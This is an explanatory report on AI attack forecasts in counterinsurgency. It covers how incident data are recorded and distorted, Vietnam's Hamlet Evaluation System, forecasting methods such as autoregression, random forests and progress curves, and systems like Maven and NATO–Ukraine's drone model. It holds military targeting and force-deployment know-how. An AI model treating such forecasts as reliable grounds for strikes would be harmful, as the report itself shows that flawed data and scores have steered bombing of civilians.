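# AI forecasts in counterinsurgency: how reliable they are and how they shape the deployment of forces

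## Attack forecasts in counterinsurgency and the decisions they feed

Counterinsurgency is a campaign by a government or its allies against an armed movement that operates among the population. The army rarely has enough soldiers to guard every road, market and police post, and it seldom knows which of them the insurgents will attack next. Software can use records of earlier violence to produce an attack forecast, an estimate of where and when more violence is likely. Commanders can then use the forecast to move troops, protect places or launch strikes.

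*Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (Kott and Skarin, 2016) defines an insurgency as an organized movement that uses armed violence to overthrow a country's government, often while hiding among civilians and using them for support tasks. The hiding matters most for forecasting, because an army can watch and count rebels who fight in the open but not a man who plants a bomb at night and opens his shop the next morning. The counterinsurgent side may be a democracy with majority support, a dictatorship, a colonial administration, or a government that depends on foreign troops. Foreign troops tend to know a district less well than its residents do, and a statistical estimate may look like a way to make up some of the difference.

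The army does have a log of past attacks, with dates, places and types. If attacks recur in the same places, or follow market days or the weather, the log offers some help in forecasting next week's attacks. Even a modest improvement on guesswork could be useful when one platoon must cover ten villages.

A platoon in the wrong village may also do harm. Kott and Skarin summarize counterinsurgency theorist David Galula's view that most civilians are neutral and shift their support according to what each side offers or does to them. They also cite the US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which stresses that using force can deepen resentment of the forces using it. In their diagram of the Irish War of Independence, insurgent attacks lead to tighter British security measures, which reduce the number of insurgents through arrests but also add to the resentment that brings in recruits.

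People can know the direction of these effects without knowing their size. In the debate over the Surge, the temporary increase of US troops in Iraq in 2007, most participants probably agreed that more soldiers could make some Iraqis safer, anger others, and either give the Iraqi government time or make it complacent. According to Kott and Skarin, they disagreed about how large each effect would be. Most senior US military leaders expected the Surge to do more harm than good. President Bush ordered it anyway, and the insurgency had shrunk considerably by mid-2008, though opinions still differ on whether the extra troops were the reason. Kott and Skarin use the episode to argue for quantitative models, but they concede that few people would claim a model can reliably predict the course of a whole insurgency. A district forecast is narrower, estimating only whether a bomb is likely on a certain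 road this week.

### Detecting, forecasting and recommending

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, forecasts or recommendations but does not act. Armies had such systems long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always yields the same answer, and anyone can check the formula. Newer systems instead find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

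People now call nearly all of this "AI." Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* for dropping the label as far as possible, because a criticism of one kind of military system does not always apply to another. For attack warnings, the important distinction is between detecting, forecasting and recommending.

Detection concerns the present. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts and uses image-recognition models to find and track vehicles and structures. By Palantir's account, it can also notify users when the data meet a condition they have set. A notice that twelve trucks have gathered at a crossroads is a detection rather than a forecast, because a second drone pass can check whether the trucks are there now.

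Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, because it concerns something that has not happened. A 30 percent chance of an attack is consistent with both an attack and a quiet week, so analysts can judge whether such forecasts are reliable only by comparing many of them with what happened.

A recommendation also requires a view of what the army wants and what it can spare. In October 2026, Ukraine and NATO presented a prototype, "Model No. 32", that drafts plans for artillery operations, according to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, which relays the Ukrainian defense ministry's announcement. The model takes in the mission's requirements, the available weapons and ammunition, and the firing positions. It then discards plans that logistics, ballistics or engagement zones rule out, and ranks the rest. Somebody had to choose the criteria for that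 ranking, such as speed, economy of shells or the safety of the gun crews. A poor choice of criteria can lead to a poor recommendation even when every fact and forecast behind it is right.

The boundary of "does not itself act" is less clear in practice than in the definition. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions that mark an AI-enabled decision-support system, including automating steps that carry out a decision, such as writing and transmitting target assignments or execution orders to units. A person still decides, but the same software supplies the information beforehand and handles the orders afterward. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons governs weapons, not software that advises a person, so it matters a good deal exactly where the human decision falls.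 Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a related reason. It implies that the software strengthens human judgment, when it may also weaken it, for instance through automation bias, or relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants.

### Places and people

An area forecast estimates the chance or amount of violence in a given place and period. A person score measures how strongly data link an individual to an armed group. Both may come from the same intelligence database and appear on the same screen, but their errors affect different people. A wrong area forecast can send a patrol to a quiet valley for a week and make its residents queue at a checkpoint needlessly, while a wrong person score affects one named individual, who probably does not know that the score exists.

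Errors are easier to find in area forecasts than in scores for individuals. An army that keeps decent records can compare its forecast for a valley with the attacks that occurred there that week. A person's score estimates their connection to insurgents, which no event may ever confirm or refute. If the army kills or detains the person because of the score, it may lose the chance to learn more.

Armies can use both area forecasts and person scores for protection, such as guarding a town or rerouting a convoy, or for lethal attacks, such as raids with orders to kill, shelling and air strikes. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly mark people and buildings for attack, but a person score may do no more than keep a job applicant out of a police station, and a map of places can direct artillery. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026)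 describes a model that its creator first built to estimate where endangered birds concentrate and in what numbers, and then adapted to Russian troops. She stresses that it analyzes patterns of activity and does not track individuals. That answers a concern about surveillance of particular people, but commanders could still use a map of troop concentrations to avoid the troops or to shell them.

How certain a forecast must be depends on the decision a commander will base on it. If a detour adds an hour to a convoy's trip, a 30 percent chance of a bomb on the usual road may be reason enough to take the detour. The same 30 percent does not justify firing on the village beside that road, because the likelihood that an attack will come from a village does not identify anyone in it as a fighter.

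### One warning, from report to report

An invented case shows how a headquarters handles a forecast. A brigade holds a district divided into twelve sectors. Over eight weeks, army patrols and local police log nine reports of roadside bombs in one sector, an eastern valley, each with a date, a grid reference and a type. Two of the reports describe the same explosion, which the army and the police each logged. Three western sectors have almost no recorded incidents, partly because hardly any patrols go there.

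Some reports may never reach the software. In their case studies of ammunition resupply and air tasking, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that individual units held much of the necessary data, often in slides or unit-specific spreadsheets. They judged access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Incident logs could easily have the same problem, and the model would then have only the reports that someone had time to retype.

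On Sunday evening the model estimates, for each sector, the chance of at least one attack in the next seven days. The valley gets 30 percent and most other sectors about 5. The duplicate entry has raised the valley's figure, and the model has treated the lack of reports from the west as a lack of attacks. The model's definition of an attack also includes a shot at an empty watchtower, while the brigade mainly wants to know about bombs on roads.

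An intelligence analyst spots the duplicate in the model's output. An informant has also told her that the bomb-makers have moved west. She cannot rerun the model before the morning briefing, so she puts both points in a note, which could make the warning more accurate or less. The duplicate is a plain mistake, but the informant may be repeating a rumor or settling a score, and an analyst who adjusts figures by hand after every such tip may end up with less accurate figures than the model's.

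The forecast gave the valley a better than even chance of a quiet week, but the map at the briefing shows it as a red square. The note is still in her folder, and nothing on the slide distinguishes a 30 percent chance of attack from an 80 percent chance. An officer who sees one red square among eleven green ones will reasonably assume that an attack is coming.

The commander's only spare platoon has been watching the highway in the west. To guard against the predicted attack, he sends it to the valley and moves Thursday's supply convoy to another road. The detour takes little effort, but moving the platoon is harder to assess. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have covered whether soldiers in the valley would prevent a bombing there, or how much less safe the highway would be without them.

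The valley stays quiet, but on Friday a bomb on the highway wounds two soldiers. These events don't show that the model failed, as one staff officer concludes, or that the platoon scared the bombers off, as another does. With a 30 percent chance of an attack in the valley, a week without one was the likelier outcome with or without the platoon. Nobody can rerun the week to find out what would have happened if the platoon had stayed on the highway.

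The forecast also affects the data used for the next one. The platoon has searched the valley every day and found two old weapons caches. If a clerk files them as new incidents, the valley's count rises, and next Sunday's forecast may rise too. The highway has lost its regular patrol, so smaller incidents there go unrecorded.

An investigator looking into how the two soldiers were wounded would need Sunday's figures, the analyst's note and the slide. If the brigade archived only the slide, the investigator could not know that someone had warned of danger in the west before the platoon left that area.

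### Systems in use in 2026

The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq campaign of 2003. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that direct American operations, had licenses for it.

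These figures show how few people the system needs and how widely it has spread, but not whether a headquarters with a hundredth of the staff chooses better or worse targets than its predecessor. The staffing comparison also spans 19 years in which sensors and communications changed along with the software. The public evidence on Maven concerns how quickly and with how few people a staff can process targets. It does not establish whether the system can forecast an attack or how often such a forecast would be right. Speed may also come at the expense of checking. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that take hours or days to seconds, while humans keep the final decision on what to shoot. The analyst in the invented district needed a night to notice one duplicate entry and did not have time to correct it.

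"Model No. 13," which Ukraine and NATO presented alongside the artillery planner, is an actual forecasting system. It predicts Russian drone activity near the front line from past activity, the weather and the current battlefield situation. Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* reports further details that a representative of the joint NATO–Ukraine center that supported the work gave later in October. The report is third-hand, taken from the Moscow Times, which cited Business Insider. The model divides the area from 5 to 50 kilometers beyond the line of contact into cells. For each cell it gives the expected intensity of drone strikes and reconnaissance on the following day, the level of threat and how that level is changing, and a range of possible values. Commands use the resulting map to place troops and equipment, and front-line units have reportedly begun working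 with it. It is an area forecast with a mainly protective purpose, and a commander could learn more from its range of values than from a red square on a map.

The model's accuracy is unknown outside the project. The ministry said that developers had tested it on real data and that it identifies the intensity, area, time and type of drone use "with a high degree of probability," a claim that nobody can check. Kommersant's *Атаки российских дронов на Украину спрогнозируют с помощью ИИ* pointed out on October 14 that the ministry had published no accuracy figures, lead time or data period. Kommersant is a Russian newspaper and not a neutral source on a Ukrainian tool against Russian drones, but the Ukrainian reports support it on this point. The later interview gave a lead time of one day, but no success rate and no figure for how often the true level of activity falls inside the stated range.

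Both systems are best known for their use in wars between states, and their results there are limited evidence about counterinsurgency. Model No. 13 uses distance from the front line as an input, and most insurgencies have no front line. It also models a regular army that flies many drones every day, and Ukrainian forces watch for those drones and have good reason to record them. An insurgent group that plants two bombs a month produces far less data, and much of it depends on who was patrolling nearby and whether villagers chose to talk.

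## Choosing what to forecast and checking the incident data

The brigade in the invented district had set its model to estimate the chance of at least one attack anywhere in the sector in the next seven days, which came to 30 percent for the valley. A different definition of an attack, a smaller area or a shorter window would have produced another number from the same reports. Whoever sets up a forecast has to decide which events count, how big the areas are, how long the window lasts and how much warning the troops need. It is best to make these choices before anyone has seen which combination makes the model appear most accurate.

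### Which events count

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, or ACLED, collects reports of political violence and protest and sorts them into six types. ACCORD's *Nigeria, Third Quarter 2020* (2021) lists 825 ACLED incidents from July to September 2020, and its *Nigeria, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021) lists 922 for the next three months. The total rose by 12 percent, but most of the additional incidents were protests. Battles, explosions and violence against civilians together rose by only 3 percent, from 519 to 534. Incidents of any type with at least one death rose by 20 percent, from 340 to 408. Explosions and other remote violence, which include air strikes, shelling and planted bombs, fell from 50 incidents to 45, though the deaths they caused rose from 303 to 402. Depending on the measure chosen, an officer could use these records to report that violence had risen slightly,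 that it had risen considerably, or that explosions had become less frequent.

The sensible choice of what to forecast depends on the decision it will inform. A convoy commander cares about bombs on the roads his trucks use, probably including those that engineers found and defused. Leaving out the defused bombs would make a well-searched road look safe, while including them makes it look dangerous partly because engineers search it so often. Either rule is defensible if clerks apply it everywhere, but sectors that use different rules can't be compared.

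Forecasters also choose whether to predict the chance of any attack or the expected number of attacks or deaths. The chance of an attack is enough to decide whether to reroute a convoy, but a field hospital needs an estimate of casualties to decide how much blood to stock.

### Smaller areas and shorter windows

Suppose insurgents carry out 48 attacks a year in the invented district, independently of each other and spread evenly across its twelve sectors and the year. If *m* attacks are expected in an area and window, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*). For one sector in one week, *m* is 48 / (12 × 52), or about 0.077, so the chance is about 7 percent.

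| Area and window | Chance of at least one attack | Forecasts per year | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| District, one month | 98% | 12 | Asking for reinforcements |
| District, one week | 60% | 52 | Setting an alert level |
| Sector, one month | 28% | 144 | Choosing where to base a platoon |
| Sector, one week | 7% | 624 | Moving a platoon |
| Sector, one day | 1% | 4,380 | Timing a patrol |
| One kilometer of road, one day (50 km of road per sector) | 0.02% | 219,000 | Sending engineers to search |

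A commander can act more precisely on the forecasts lower in the table. But dividing the district into sectors doesn't add attacks, so the average sector has only four a year from which to estimate its risk. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four recorded attacks are compatible with an underlying rate of about one to ten a year, so the sector's weekly chance of attack could be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. For the whole district, 48 attacks narrow the weekly chance to between 49 and 71 percent. Two sectors that recorded two and seven attacks may be equally dangerous, and a map that colors them differently may reflect only chance. Real attacks tend to cluster, which usually makes the uncertainty greater than these ranges show. Even a good model also produces more false alarms for each correct warning when events are rare.

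The placement of sector boundaries matters as well as the size of the sectors. If the boundary between two sectors runs along a road with six bombs on it, each sector's count may include only three of them, and neither sector stands out.

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, dealt with the rarity of violence by using much coarser units. They forecast communal violence in West Africa, meaning fights between non-state groups organized around a shared identity, such as farmers and herders. They used a grid because herders cross borders. Each cell was about 55 kilometers on a side, and each time window was three months. Even so, only about 3 percent of their observations contained any recorded communal violence. In the four windows of 2020 the share was around 6 percent, so a forecast of "no violence" for every cell would have been right about 94 percent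 of the time while missing every case of recorded violence. A three-month warning for a cell of roughly 3,000 square kilometers could help a ministry decide where to station police, but a platoon leader could not use it to choose which road to watch. Mittermaier and Gottwick accept that more detail brings more uncertainty, and they advise treating such forecasts as risk assessments rather than statements of what will happen.

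Warning time is the gap between when a headquarters receives a forecast and when the forecast period starts. If a platoon needs two days to move and incident reports take three days to reach the database, the model has to forecast at least five days beyond its newest complete data. Developers can easily overlook the reporting delay when they test a model on old records, because the late reports have all arrived by then.

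### How an attack gets into the record

An attack enters the data only if somebody sees it, or what it left behind, and tells somebody else. ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which also lists violent incidents by place and date, depend mostly on news reports. They will probably record a bombing in a market town with a radio station and good phone coverage, but miss a threat against a teacher in a village that no reporter visits. Insurgents or governments may also stop people from talking.

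A coder then turns the report into data. If a newspaper writes that gunmen attacked a village near a certain town over the weekend, the coder has to choose coordinates and a date. Using the town's coordinates concentrates the recorded attacks in towns and makes the roads between them look safe. Using the publication date can record a Saturday attack as happening on Monday, which hardly matters in a quarterly forecast but can ruin a daily one.

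Military logs are compiled from reports by soldiers, police and their allies. A patrol under fire radios its headquarters, where a duty officer records the time, grid reference and type of incident. For attacks on troops, this is usually faster and more exact than the news, and it includes small incidents that the news leaves out. The logs are much weaker on what insurgents do to civilians and on events in areas nobody patrols. Two swapped digits in a grid reference can misplace a bombing by kilometers, and a hurried clerk may enter the location of the patrol's base instead of the explosion. Armies often log events in universal time, in which 2 a.m. in Kabul is 9:30 p.m. the previous day, so a night attack can get two dates when someone combines army and police records.

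An armed force can keep poor records even of its own actions. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used US Air Force data to study the bombing of South Vietnam and found no target listed for 71 percent of the strikes in their sample. The Air Force changed databases during the period, and for some months the two databases contain different incidents. The coordinates show roughly where aircraft dropped their bombs but not what the bombs hit.

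Dell and Querubin nonetheless consider the military's records of attacks and of its own side's operations and casualties well measured. They distrust its figures for casualties among the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Daddis (2009) reports in *No Sure Victory* that several internal studies investigated suspected errors in the counts of enemy dead and could recommend only that commanders take more care. An army has to account for its own dead by name, but it may estimate enemy deaths from a quick look at a tree line. A forecaster can therefore reasonably trust some columns of a log and ignore others.

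Combining news and military records helps to find gaps, but it also produces duplicates when both sources record the same attack. An analyst might treat two records as the same bombing if they are within two kilometers and one day of each other. A looser rule will merge separate attacks, and a stricter one will count some attacks twice.

### Two maps of violence in Nigeria

Two datasets built for similar purposes can differ on where violence occurs. Mittermaier and Gottwick compared ACLED and UCDP's 2020 data on Nigeria, after removing protests, riots and "strategic developments" from ACLED because UCDP does not cover them. ACLED still showed far more violence in central and northeastern Nigeria than UCDP did.

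The difference comes largely from the rules for inclusion. UCDP concentrates on organized actors and includes them only if their violence reaches a minimum level, while ACLED's rules are broader. UCDP may therefore leave out clashes between farmers and herders, which are often small and may involve people who belong to no lasting organization. A threshold based on deaths can exclude many events. In ACCORD's figures for the last quarter of 2020, a third of the battles, explosions and attacks on civilians involved no recorded death.

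Mittermaier and Gottwick chose ACLED, partly because its concentrations of violence matched written accounts of the farmer–herder conflict. This is a useful check, but the people who write such accounts may read the same newspapers as ACLED's coders. UCDP might be better for an army fighting one organized insurgent group. Such an army may not want village feuds in its data, since soldiers prepared for ambushes are poorly suited to handling a dispute over grazing.

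The choice of dataset matters even more because past violence is by far the strongest predictor in current conflict models, as Mittermaier and Gottwick note. A model trained on UCDP would rate central Nigeria as calmer than a model trained on ACLED would, and commanders might send troops elsewhere. Testing the UCDP model against later UCDP data would not reveal the problem, because the same kinds of incidents would be missing from the test data.

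### Why a district looks quiet

An area with no incidents on the map may be peaceful, unobserved, or so firmly under insurgent control that the insurgents have no one left to fight there. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, found that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had over the territory. The number of killings is therefore a poor measure of insurgent strength, since a group that already governs a village may have little reason to kill anyone there.

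The simplest check is to count how often anyone could have noticed an attack. Suppose one of the invented western sectors had patrols on 90 days and another on 2, and neither logged an attack. With 95 percent confidence, an analyst can rule out a daily chance of attack much above 3 percent in the first sector, but cannot rule out even a 75 percent chance in the second. The database will probably show zero for both, though the entry for the second should be "unknown."

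Sources other than patrols can help check the incident log. Clinics treat blast wounds, bus companies know which roads their drivers refuse to use, and a phone survey can reach some villages that soldiers do not. If these sources report attacks that are missing from the log, the district looked peaceful only because patrols had not observed the attacks.

Telling peace from insurgent control requires different questions, such as whether officials sleep in the village or drive back to the district town before dark, who collects taxes, and who settles land disputes. The Vietnamese data that Dell and Querubin used include whether people held the posts on the village committee, whether the local government collected taxes, and whether the Viet Cong's political branch was active. If patrols pass through unharmed but every shopkeeper pays the insurgents, the insurgents may be leaving the patrols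 alone. Sending in more soldiers to find out may help, but their presence will also change what gets recorded.

### Scoring villages in Vietnam

The US mission in South Vietnam tried to answer such questions for the whole country with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967. Every month, American district advisors graded each hamlet, or small settlement, on military, political, economic and social conditions. The grades ran from A, for a fully pacified hamlet, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under the Viet Cong. Staff at province level reviewed the grades, and clerks in Saigon entered them into a computer. The system produced an average of 90,000 pages of reports a month, according to History News Network.

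The Army soon hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check whether the grades were reliable. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) questioned advisors in 40 districts about their methods. Of the 40, 36 named their own knowledge as a source and 30 named the Vietnamese district chief, who may have benefited from good grades. Only 18 knew any Vietnamese.

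Students from Saigon University then interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts turned the interviews into grades and measured their correlation with the advisors' grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On security, the advisors' grades had a correlation of 0.53 with the grades from the hamlet chiefs' interviews and also with the analysts' own judgments. On development, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.14. The overall correlation with the residents' accounts was 0.07. Advisors' and residents' grades were within one letter of each other in 68.9 percent of hamlets, compared with 66.8 percent expected by chance.

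Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for security trends and sound down to district level, but not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. They noted that they had measured whether observers agreed, not whether they were right. The residents' low correlation is weaker evidence against the advisors than it looks, because residents could comment on only 16 of the system's 35 topics.

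The larger weakness was that the sample included no hamlets in the E or Viet Cong categories, because the interviewers could not safely enter them. Advisors also had trouble visiting hamlets where the insurgents were strongest, so the grades there were based on less evidence. In the districts that advisors considered least secure, 2 of 11 advisors visited at least 80 percent of their hamlets, compared with 14 of 28 elsewhere.

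The evidence on pressure to show progress is mixed, and widespread cheating by advisors remains unproven. Only one advisor in the 1968 study said that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades, and Pool and colleagues found no tendency for grades to rise over an advisor's tour. They could not rule out that advisors left some declines unreported, and an officer might hesitate to admit inflating grades even if promised anonymity. David Donovan, who saw the data collection in Vietnam, claimed in a memoir that advisors rushed the work, passed it to subordinates and inflated the results over time. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores in their later data tended to fall. Daddis gives better evidence of pressure higher up. Between May and October 1967, the US command reported steady gains in A-grade hamlets well before it was sure the data were accurate.

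After two studies in 1968 found that hamlet grades did not always match conditions, the US replaced the advisors' overall judgments with a formula. According to Dell and Querubin, advisory staff answered 169 questions monthly or quarterly, and a computer used most of the answers to calculate nineteen partial scores. For each partial score, the computer first treated grades A to E as equally likely, then adjusted those probabilities with each answer, using estimates of how common that answer would be for hamlets of each grade.

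In an invented example with one question, insurgents attack 2 percent of A hamlets in a given month, 5 percent of B hamlets, 15 percent of C, 30 percent of D and 48 percent of E. These figures happen to add up to 100, so if all five grades are equally likely beforehand and an advisor reports an attack, they are also the probabilities that the hamlet belongs to each grade. With five points for an A and one for an E, the average is 1.83, which rounds to 2, a D. But insurgents may rarely attack hamlets they already control. If the figure for E were 3 percent instead of 48, the same report would give an average of 2.51, which rounds to 3, a C.

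The real estimates came from a survey of officers in the field, whose answers varied widely and often did not add up to one. The designers threw out the extreme answers and averaged the rest. The system's architect, John Penquite, remarked that there were no experts on Vietnam. The computer then rounded each partial score to a whole number, so that 4.4999 became a B and 4.5001 became an A, and combined the rounded scores into one security grade.

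Air planners used the final grade as one of several factors in choosing targets for bombing missions planned in advance. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below the cutoffs with hamlets just above them, since the two groups should otherwise have been similar. For those just below, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher in the next quarter, against an average of 28 percent. The cutoffs had no such effect in 1969, when the computer produced the scores but nobody distributed them. Pool and colleagues had warned against using the original grades to plan hamlet by hamlet, yet a rounding rule in the new version influenced which hamlets the US bombed.

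### Questions for any incident dataset

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders ask how developers collected a system's data, how often they update them and what irregularities the data may contain. A reviewer of an attack forecast can make these questions more specific:

- What does someone have to see or hear before an incident enters the data? Giving two clerks the same twenty raw reports will show whether the written definition is clear enough to use.
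- When did the definitions, forms or software change? After a revision of the Hamlet Evaluation System in May 1967, between 68 and 91 percent of advisors changed grades in June. Pool and colleagues recommended marking a grade with an asterisk when only the advisor's view of the hamlet had changed.
- Can the analyst recover the data as they stood on the day of the forecast? ACCORD's *Nigeria, Year 2020* (2021) uses ACLED data from March 12, 2021, and a forecaster working in December 2020 would not have had that version.
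- How many incidents share exactly the same coordinates or fall on the first of the month? A large cluster may be a clerk's default entry.
- Does a blank mean that observers saw nothing or that nobody reported? Patrol records for the same weeks should settle most cases.
- Does anyone who supplies the numbers gain or lose by them? If so, the reviewer needs at least one source outside that chain of command.
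- How much does the forecast map change with a different dataset or definition? If the main danger area moves to another province, the commander should see both maps before he sends anyone.

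## How the models produce a forecast

Once a headquarters has decided what to forecast and checked its records, a model turns those records into a number. The published methods range from sums that can be done on paper to language models with billions of parameters. All of them rely on some past pattern continuing, but the pattern differs between methods. A reviewer who knows which pattern a model relies on can often predict where its forecasts will go wrong.

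### Weighted sums of recent violence

Autoregression forecasts next month's violence as a weighted sum of the violence in recent months. With three months of history, the formula is:

next month = *c* + *a*₁ × (last month) + *a*₂ × (the month before) + *a*₃ × (the month before that)

The software chooses the constant *c* and the weights *a* that minimize the squared errors on past months. Suppose that for the invented district it finds a constant of 0.8 and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Insurgents carried out 10 attacks in June, 6 in May and 4 in April. The forecast for July is 0.8 + 5 + 1.2 + 0.4, or 7.4 attacks. For August, the software uses this forecast in place of the unknown July count and gets 7.1. The September forecast is 6.8.

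Although attacks have climbed from 4 to 10 a month, the forecast for July is only 7.4, because the three weights add up to 0.8, which pulls each forecast back toward the district's long-run average of 4. That is often sensible, since a more ordinary month tends to follow a very bad one. It fails when the link between one month and the next changes. The July forecast would still be 7.4 if the insurgents received a truckload of explosives on June 30 or agreed to a ceasefire. In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) make the same criticism of every model that relies on past violence, which is that it can't predict that a conflict will start, escalate or end until the change has begun to show in the records.

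Developers can add other inputs to the sum. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, fitted a separate equation for each of 35 countries, with about 750 candidate variables covering past deaths, the economy, political institutions and events in the news. They had at most 368 months of data per country. With more variables than months, an ordinary fit would find weights that match the past by accident. They therefore chose the weights that minimize:

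average squared error + (λ/2) × [(1 − α) × sum of squared weights + 2α × sum of absolute weights]

The second part penalizes large weights, using both their absolute values and their squares. The absolute-value term sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops those variables, while the squared term spreads weight among variables that rise and fall together. Attinà and colleagues set α, the balance between the two terms, at 0.5 and chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by testing different values on past data. In 9 of the 35 countries, the method found no solution because the data varied too little, so the researchers used the country's historical average instead. A quiet district could easily have the same problem, and its staff should know if the forecast on their screen is just a historical average.

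The equation forecasts the change in the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths, two to seven months ahead. On that scale, a rise from 0 deaths to 1 is the same size as a rise from 20 to 41. The scale keeps a few very violent months from dominating the fit, but the output needs careful reading because a commander would be unlikely to treat those two changes as equal.

### Decision trees and ranges

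A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the area had an attack in the last three months and, if so, whether a neighboring area had one too. The software chooses the questions that best separate past cases with an attack from those without one. Each path through the questions ends in a group of similar past cases called a leaf. If 12 of the 100 cases in a leaf had an attack, the tree gives a new case in that leaf a 12 percent chance of an attack.

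A single tree depends too much on chance patterns in the data, so a random forest uses hundreds. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the records, chooses each question from a random handful of variables, and then averages the trees' forecasts. XGBoost, another common method, builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike a weighted sum, trees can capture how variables act in combination without anyone specifying the combinations beforehand. For instance, rain might matter only on unpaved roads.

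The software can produce a range by keeping all the outcomes in a leaf instead of only their average. Suppose ten of the past cases in a leaf had deaths, and the counts were 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40. The average for these ten is 8.4, but half of them had three deaths or fewer.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) forecasts monthly deaths from violence in 13,110 grid cells across Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 kilometers on a side. In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4 percent of the cells, or roughly 50, had any deaths. One set of decision trees estimates the chance that a cell will have any deaths. A second set, trained only on cells and months with deaths, estimates how many there would be. Together they produce a list of 1,000 possible outcomes for each cell and month. If the first set gives a 12 percent chance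 of deaths, 880 of those outcomes are zero and the other 120 are drawn at random from the second set's estimates.

With the ten outcomes above as the second step, such a list would contain about 48 entries of six or more deaths, including about 12 of 40. The average of the whole list is 1. A report of "one death expected" would omit the 88 percent chance of no deaths and the 1.2 percent chance of 40. A field hospital needs to know the risk of 40 deaths to plan its blood supply.

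A model that forecasts further ahead also has to be trained on older conditions. Mittermaier and colleagues trained a separate model for each of twelve lead times, from 3 to 14 months. To forecast December 2018 from data that ended in October 2017, they could train the model only on conditions up to August 2016, because each month's conditions had to be matched with what happened 14 months later. If insurgents had changed their methods in early 2017, the training data would not yet have shown how conditions that year related to violence 14 months later.

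Mittermaier and colleagues give examples of two kinds of miss. The model failed to predict a significant number of deaths in a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, where more than 99 percent of the entries were zero. It also gave a noticeable risk to quiet cells because they were close to active fighting. It was better at predicting where people would die than when. A forest relies on similar past cases, and it has few of them when an attack is of a new kind or happens in a place with no history of such attacks. A forest that returns only past outcomes also can't forecast more deaths than the worst case in its training data.

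Local data may not solve this. Attinà and colleagues modeled each country separately because the causes of conflict differ, but Mittermaier and colleagues got slightly worse results from separate models for six regions than from one model for the whole area. They also required each region to have at least 1,000 cell-months with deaths. The invented district, with 48 attacks a year, would need more than 20 years to record 1,000 attacks of any kind. A model for one district will probably have to rely on patterns learned from other places, and the reviewer should ask which places. Neural networks usually need even more data. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) applies one to conflict deaths by country and grid cell, but Mittermaier and colleagues write that such methods have not yet fulfilled their potential in this field, probably because conflict is so rare.

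### The progress curve for fatal attacks

Factories often take less time to make each additional unit as workers gain experience. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied the formula for this "progress curve" to insurgents. They defined a fatal day as one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province, and modeled the gaps between such days:

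τₙ = τ₁*n*^(−*b*)

Here τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the *n*th, and *b* sets how quickly the intervals shrink. If τ₁ is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the next three intervals are 71, 58 and 50 days, so the fifth fatal day comes about 278 days after the first. The intervals stay the same if *b* is zero and get longer if it is negative.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as an arms race. Insurgents find new tactics, the army finds counters, and the insurgents' lead rises and falls like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. The researchers assume that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to this lead. The count's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses, which gives a *b* of 0.5. The value of *b* is 1 or more if the army never adapts and near 0 if it counters every move well. The theory allows almost any value that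 isn't negative, so observed values scattered around 0.5 support it only weakly.

Johnson and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that an analyst can estimate *b* from the first interval, τ₁, alone. Across the Afghan provinces with enough fatal days, they found that *b* was close to 0.91 × log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25, so a first interval of 100 days gives a *b* of 0.57. They reported that their forecasts agreed surprisingly well with the dates of later fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, sometimes years ahead. Results were fairly similar in other Afghan provinces and in Iraq before the Surge. The worst forecast had the right order of magnitude, though a forecast could meet that standard and still be wrong by several months.

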